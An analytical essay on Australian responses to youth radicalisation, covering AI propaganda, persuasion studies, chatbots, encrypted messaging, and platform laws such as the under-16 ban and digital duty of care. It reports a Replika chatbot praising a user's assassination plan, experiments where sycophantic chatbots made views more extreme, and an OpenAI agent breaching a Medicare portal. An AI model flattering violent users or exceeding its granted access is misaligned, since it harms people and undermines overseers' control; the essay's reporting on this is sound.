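Generative AI could speed up radicalisation by making propaganda easier to produce. A small group can use it to make images and videos that once required skilled people, translate them into many languages, and write different versions for different audiences. People would then see more propaganda, some of it better suited to them.

By late 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms remove terrorist content, had collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. That was a small amount compared with everything else these groups put out, and the count is now three years old. It also doesn't measure how many people saw the material, or whether it influenced them more than the human-made propaganda they would otherwise have seen.

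Experiments on persuasion come closer to that question. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns, articles on the same themes by the language model GPT-3, or nothing. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47% of those who read the original. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was therefore nearly as persuasive as the human propagandists, and today's models are far more capable.

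*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The small effect of tailoring somewhat weakens the fear of propaganda designed for each vulnerable teenager, but the gains from training suggest that someone could deliberately build a persuasive chatbot.

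Both experiments measured ordinary adults' opinions on political questions. Agreeing with a claim about foreign policy is very different from accepting that it is right to kill people, and ethics committees would not approve a study that tried to persuade teenagers that killing is right. The experiments support Burgess's forecast that AI will help disinformation, but they support his forecast about radicalisation only indirectly.

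### Chatbots as companions and advisers

A chatbot could also influence someone directly. A lonely or angry person might confide in it, receive agreeable replies, and come back more certain of their views. Unlike an extremist recruiter, a chatbot has no cause of its own, but it is available at any hour and will usually keep replying however long the conversation runs.

In the best-known case, which took place in England, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. He told it he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. But he had earlier applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, and he had become psychotic by the time of the attack. The chatbot seems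 to have encouraged a plan he already had.

Experiments suggest that the effect depends on how the chatbot behaves. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, comparing chatbots that agreed with users on political topics with chatbots that challenged them. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while one with a challenging chatbot made them less so.

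People in the second study also preferred the agreeable chatbots. This is the more worrying result because, outside an experiment, extremists can leave a chatbot that argues with them for one that agrees. But the people in these studies held ordinary political opinions or believed conspiracy theories, and neither team tested support for violence.

### The police evidence of October 2026

Sandra Booth of the AFP named AI among the causes of people being radicalised within days, and said it was also lowering the skill needed to manipulate and radicalise people, Xinhua reported. The second claim fits what generative AI can do, since someone with poor English, for example, can now use it to write convincing messages to an Australian teenager.

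Her claim about speed was not new, since AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett had used almost the same words to senators in May. Wong and Garbutt-Young report that police at the time attributed the change to social media, gaming platforms, online forums, the dark web and private chats. In *AFP Commissioner Statement on Funding of Counter-Terrorism Online Centre*, Barrett partly blamed "existing and emerging technology". By October the police were naming AI as a cause of the same change, but Xinhua's account of Booth's evidence includes no case, count or measurement to support that. The figures in the May report were about the ages of people charged, not how fast they had radicalised.

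A week after Booth's appearance, Barrett told senators that online hate had moved into real life and that technology had let a "pipeline of hate" into people's homes, according to The Queenslander's *Online hate is spilling into the real world, AFP warns* (2026). This claim is again about technology in general.

Police often seize suspects' phones and computers, so they are well placed to know whether a suspect used a chatbot. They could publish the share of recent cases in which the suspect discussed extremist ideas with a chatbot or received AI-made propaganda, and whether those suspects radicalised faster than the others. This would show how often AI is present, but not whether it sped up radicalisation, because people who radicalise quickly may use more of every tool.

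### Grievance, isolation and other people

Booth also blamed grievance and young people's search for purpose. An earlier police submission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Teens the main targets in counterterrorism operations*, lists more factors that can influence a young person's risk, including social dislocation, peers, mental health problems, neurodiversity, trauma and contact with extremists online. In February 2026 the AFP suggested that loneliness or a feeling of exclusion may be driving some people to look for forums where others share their views.

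These explanations partly overlap with the technological one. A lonely teenager may spend more time online, which gives a recommender more data and a chatbot more chances to agree with him. But they still affect how much of the change anyone should attribute to AI. Chen and colleagues recorded what people watched in 2020, and many of their participants had answered survey questions about women in 2018. Their model predicted that someone with the least hostile answers would spend about five seconds a week on extremist channels, and someone with the most hostile answers 51 minutes. Hostility measured in 2018 can't be the result of videos recommended in 2020, although earlier videos may have contributed to it.

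Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* on pathways to radicalisation reports that the government's Living Safe Together programme said Australians, especially young ones, were most vulnerable to violent extremism through close personal relationships. Burgess now says the likeliest attacker is a lone actor from a family with no previous connection to extremism. He adds that many of the minors ASIO has investigated had no clear ideology beyond an attraction to violence. Asking how quickly these minors adopted an extremist belief may be misleading, since they may never have adopted one.

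Burgess said ASIO had seen several teenagers who had advocated mass-casualty attacks turn away from extremism, particularly when their parents were actively involved.

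## What should technology companies do?

Burgess and the police want technology companies to give investigators access to encrypted messages under warrant, stop recommending harmful material to children, and remove extremist content. Officials often make these requests together, but each addresses a different problem, and a company could grant one and refuse the others. Access to private chats, for example, would help investigators but wouldn't remove extremist videos or change what appears in a teenager's feed.

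### Encrypted messages

In an end-to-end encrypted app, each user's phone holds a secret key that never leaves it. The sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's key can unscramble it, and the company passes along text it cannot read. A warrant lets ASIO intercept the message, as it could a letter or a phone call, but ASIO gets only the scrambled version. Burgess told the National Press Club in April 2024 that the company must be "willing and able" to help. Being able is harder, because a company that holds no keys would have to change its software.

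Burgess said encryption had damaged ASIO's coverage in 97% of its priority counter-terrorism cases in 2021. By 2024, the figure was "virtually 100%" for priority cases in both counter-terrorism and counter-espionage. These figures include cases that ASIO went on to resolve. Since popular messaging apps now encrypt by default, the figure would be high for almost any group of people.

According to Burgess, when ASIO can't read messages, it turns to surveillance, human sources and other methods. This means it can investigate fewer threats at once, and some of the methods are physically dangerous. More visible methods can also tip off the suspect. He adds that officers sometimes end up searching a home, which is more intrusive than reading messages.

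His main example was an encrypted chatroom used by Australians in a nationalist and racist network. They swapped propaganda and weapons tips with extremists overseas and discussed how to provoke a race war. ASIO was spending heavily to monitor the Australians but could not follow the conversation in real time. In another case, it took a long and difficult investigation to establish that extremists overseas had urged an Australian to commit a terrorist attack. Burgess argued that if the man had been planning an attack, quick access to his messages could have saved lives.

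Burgess wanted companies to build "lawful access solutions" for tightly controlled cases, without creating back doors or systemic weaknesses. He said he did not want new laws, new powers or the removal of end-to-end encryption. Kershaw (2024), then police commissioner, went further the same day in *National Press Club Address*. He said police forces had asked companies not to adopt end-to-end encryption until they could ensure that it protected against online crime. He also backed a declaration by 32 European police chiefs, who feared that encryption would stop companies from detecting illegal activity and from answering warrants.

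Burgess did not need new laws because Parliament had passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. The Act lets ASIO ask a company for voluntary technical help, or issue a notice requiring it to use a capability it already has. The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval, can order a company to build a new capability. But no notice may require a company to introduce a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The term includes a new ability to decrypt messages, but excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person.

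The legal question therefore turns on a technical one: can a company weaken one suspect's app and leave everyone else's as secure as before?

### Can access be limited to one suspect?

Many cryptographers doubt it. In the 2015 paper *Keys Under Doormats*, 15 computer scientists and security experts argued that a store of spare keys would be an obvious target for hackers, and that the extra complexity would create new flaws. Storing spare keys would also undermine forward secrecy, in which apps keep changing keys and deleting old ones so that a stolen key doesn't unlock past messages. Apple told the Australian Parliament in 2018 that weakening encryption for anyone weakens it for everyone. Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, said the same year that it could not put a back door in its product.

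Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a more targeted design in 2018. The company would secretly add an investigator to a suspect's chat. The encryption would stay intact and nobody would need a store of keys. In 2019, Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other companies, civil liberties groups and experts objected that the app would have to hide the extra participant, so users could no longer trust it to show who was in a conversation.

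The objection is strong. Investigators might use the feature against only one person, but the ability to add a hidden listener would exist in a service that everyone uses. A warrant limits what ASIO may do with that ability, but it does not restrain a foreign intelligence service that obtains it. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Those were phone networks, not encrypted apps, but the case shows that spies seek out systems built for lawful interception. ASIO also has to protect Australians from spies, so it has its own reasons to want secure messaging.

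Hacking the suspect's phone avoids some of this problem, because the phone displays the messages unscrambled. It can leave other people's apps alone, but it often depends on a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. It also takes time and skill, so Burgess's complaint about cost and delay would remain. In his Press Club speech, he did not describe a design that would meet his needs and answer the cryptographers' objections.

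Burgess later hinted that he might ask the government for more. In September 2024 he told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that if companies did not cooperate, he would need a private conversation with the government about what ASIO required. When Britain reportedly tried compulsion, ordering Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users in February 2025.

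The dispute was still open in late 2026. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) warned that new online safety laws could become another way to press companies to weaken encryption. They argued that weakening it would hurt law-abiding people far more than criminals. They were writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that receives funding from technology companies. The royal commission's interim finding that existing laws had not hindered the agencies gives some support to Burgess's decision not to seek new laws, but it does not settle whether companies are doing enough under the existing ones.

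### Harmful recommendations

Burgess is less precise about algorithms. In February 2025 he called on large technology companies to "step up to the plate" and stop harmful algorithms from reaching vulnerable children, according to The New Daily's *'Consider yourself warned'*. That could mean anything from ending personalised feeds for minors to removing a few violent channels from recommendations. He has also cautioned that regulation must be balanced against free speech, free choice and the free market.

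The YouTube research by Chen and colleagues suggests a fairly narrow change for people already watching extremist videos. A platform could stop recommending other extremist channels beside those videos without redesigning everyone's feed. It would still have to decide which channels count as extremist, and that decision raises the concern about free speech.

Kershaw more bluntly accused social media companies of refusing to put out the "social combustion" on their platforms, and said their "indifference and defiance is pouring accelerant on the flames". He was talking about false information that spread after two stabbing attacks in Sydney that month. Galloway reported in *Kershaw and Burgess deal with worst community division as terms expire* that one was the attack on a bishop at a church in Wakeley, and that the government was by then in court with X over footage of it.

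### The Wakeley video

After the attack on 15 April 2024, Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner and head of Australia's online safety regulator, ordered Meta and X to remove the footage. Meta complied, but X blocked the posts only for users in Australia.

eSafety argued that this was not enough, because Australians could still see the posts by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. X replied that it had complied with Australian law and that one country's regulator should not decide what the rest of the world may see.

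On 22 April the Federal Court ordered X to temporarily hide 65 posts worldwide. On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and he did not think those steps included removing it everywhere. He reasoned that a worldwide ban would let an Australian official control what people in other countries could read, and that courts elsewhere would probably refuse to enforce it. eSafety dropped the case in June.

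Blocking the Wakeley video only in Australia is least effective against the people who worry ASIO most, since Burgess says even his least sophisticated targets routinely use VPNs. It also leaves the video available to viewers overseas. In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, and British authorities later said that he had searched X for the video shortly before he set out. The case supports eSafety's view that footage left up abroad can still matter, although he had a long-standing obsession with violence and the video may have made no difference. The case does not resolve X's objection that other governments could claim the same power to block speech worldwide, including speech that Australia permits.

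### What companies must disclose

eSafety can also require companies to explain how they deal with terrorist material. In March 2024 it sent legal notices to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit. Telegram answered months late, and in February 2025 the regulator fined it nearly A$1 million.

Google's answer included a rare figure on AI misuse, 258 reports worldwide between April 2023 and February 2024 from users who suspected that someone had used its Gemini AI to make terrorist or violent extremist material. Users can be wrong, and many misuses would go unreported, so the number is a poor guide to how common the problem was. It also predates today's far more capable models. But Burgess's speeches lack this kind of evidence, and a regulator could ask for it every year.

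These notices relied on government standards called the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The digital duty of care, a law passed in November 2026, replaces those standards and the existing industry codes, as Mallesons (2026) explained when the government released a draft. The law has its own transparency rules, and how much the public learns about extremist use of AI may depend on how eSafety uses them.

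### A minimum age of 16

Parliament voted in November 2024 to stop children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Fraser and Griffiths write in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children off, and that eSafety writes the guidelines for those steps.

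The government did not present the limit mainly as a counter-terrorism measure. The communications minister set out the plan in the Australian Government's *Social Media Summit address*, at the Adelaide meeting where Burgess gave his warning about social media. She cited children's exposure to violent material and to content about drugs, self-harm and unsafe eating, but did not mention extremism. She said platforms would be responsible and children and parents would not be penalised, and conceded that young people would find ways around the rules.

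Still, the limit covers many of the people Burgess worries about. At least half the minors in ASIO's case review would have been too young for an account when ASIO first investigated them. A platform also has less information to personalise recommendations for a child without an account.

But the law leaves gaps. The Government of South Australia says children can still use messaging and online gaming services, where extremists also recruit. The law also doesn't cover children overseas, such as the 12-year-old neo-Nazi whom ASIO found in the United States. The independent MP Sophie Scamps (2026) argued that when children lie about their age, algorithms treat them as adults and the intended protections can disappear. Before the law took effect, YouTube objected that children watching without accounts would lose its parental controls.

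In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That shows the companies acted on a large scale, but a child can have several accounts and open new ones. The figure also doesn't measure how much extremist material children see.

By the middle of the year the government wanted tougher enforcement. The House of Representatives passed a bill for that purpose on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026). The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) says the bill would double the fines. The institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the bill would let eSafety go on "regulatory fishing expeditions".

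### The digital duty of care

The duty of care comes closer to what Burgess asked for, because it covers how platforms work as well as who may use them. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that online services will have to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before people get hurt. The duty takes effect in a year. Companies that breach it can be fined up to 5% of their global revenue, and users will be able to sue.

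Social media platforms will have to give users an easy-to-find switch to turn off algorithmic feeds. Services must also cover features designed to keep people online in the annual risk assessments described in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The version of the bill that Johnson and Ambrose criticised in October also required companies to keep children under 16 away from certain design features.

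A switch will help people who are tired of their feeds, but it will probably do less for a 17-year-old who likes extremist videos, because he would have to choose to use it. Rules on how platforms assess and reduce risk could help him without his cooperation, but only if companies look for extremist recommendations and eSafety checks their work.

Stan reports that the law also tightens the definition of content promoting hatred of women, which is relevant to Burgess's example of incel videos. The law bars AI chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children, which may protect some lonely teenagers but would not have covered Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, who was 19.

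The bill may also improve the evidence about algorithms. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists data access schemes and "sock puppet identities" under research and data access. Sock puppets are false accounts, like those Pecher and colleagues used to study TikTok. Better access to platform data could let outsiders test whether Australian teenagers receive the recommendations Burgess describes.

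The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* argues that the threat of fines will lead companies to take down legitimate speech. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the American ambassador made a similar objection, and that opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the next election. Google warned that the bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail, according to a headline carried by iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

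Johnson and Ambrose also say there is little research on whether particular design features cause harm. The YouTube findings partly support that criticism in the case of extremism. But rules about content carry a greater risk of over-removal than a switch that lets adults choose how their own feeds work.

### The parliamentary inquiry into AI

In August 2026 Parliament set up the AI committee that later heard Booth's evidence for the police. Much of the committee's early advice responded to a different problem, an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal in June. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training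 them in Australia. OpenAI told the inquiry it would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach.

Early access could let ASIO test whether a chatbot gives an extremist useful help or flatters a violent teenager. ASIO would learn less from it about how people use the chatbot after release, which is the subject of the police claim.

The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI and an AI safety regulator, an idea the prime minister had already raised. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* also describes proposals on copyright, workplaces and small business, but none on radicalisation. The government has not yet decided which recommendations to adopt.

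### What companies cannot do

Burgess does not expect technology companies to solve the problem by themselves, and he has said that Australia cannot arrest, regulate or spy its way out of it. ASIO and other security and police agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) made the same case in a joint paper in December 2024. *Young People and Violent Extremism* names Discord, Instagram, Roblox and TikTok among the platforms where extremists can reach young people, and asks technology companies to help. But it also calls on schools, health and social services, and families to step in earlier. Burgess's reason for acting earlier is that it is usually too late by the time ASIO and the police become involved with a young person.
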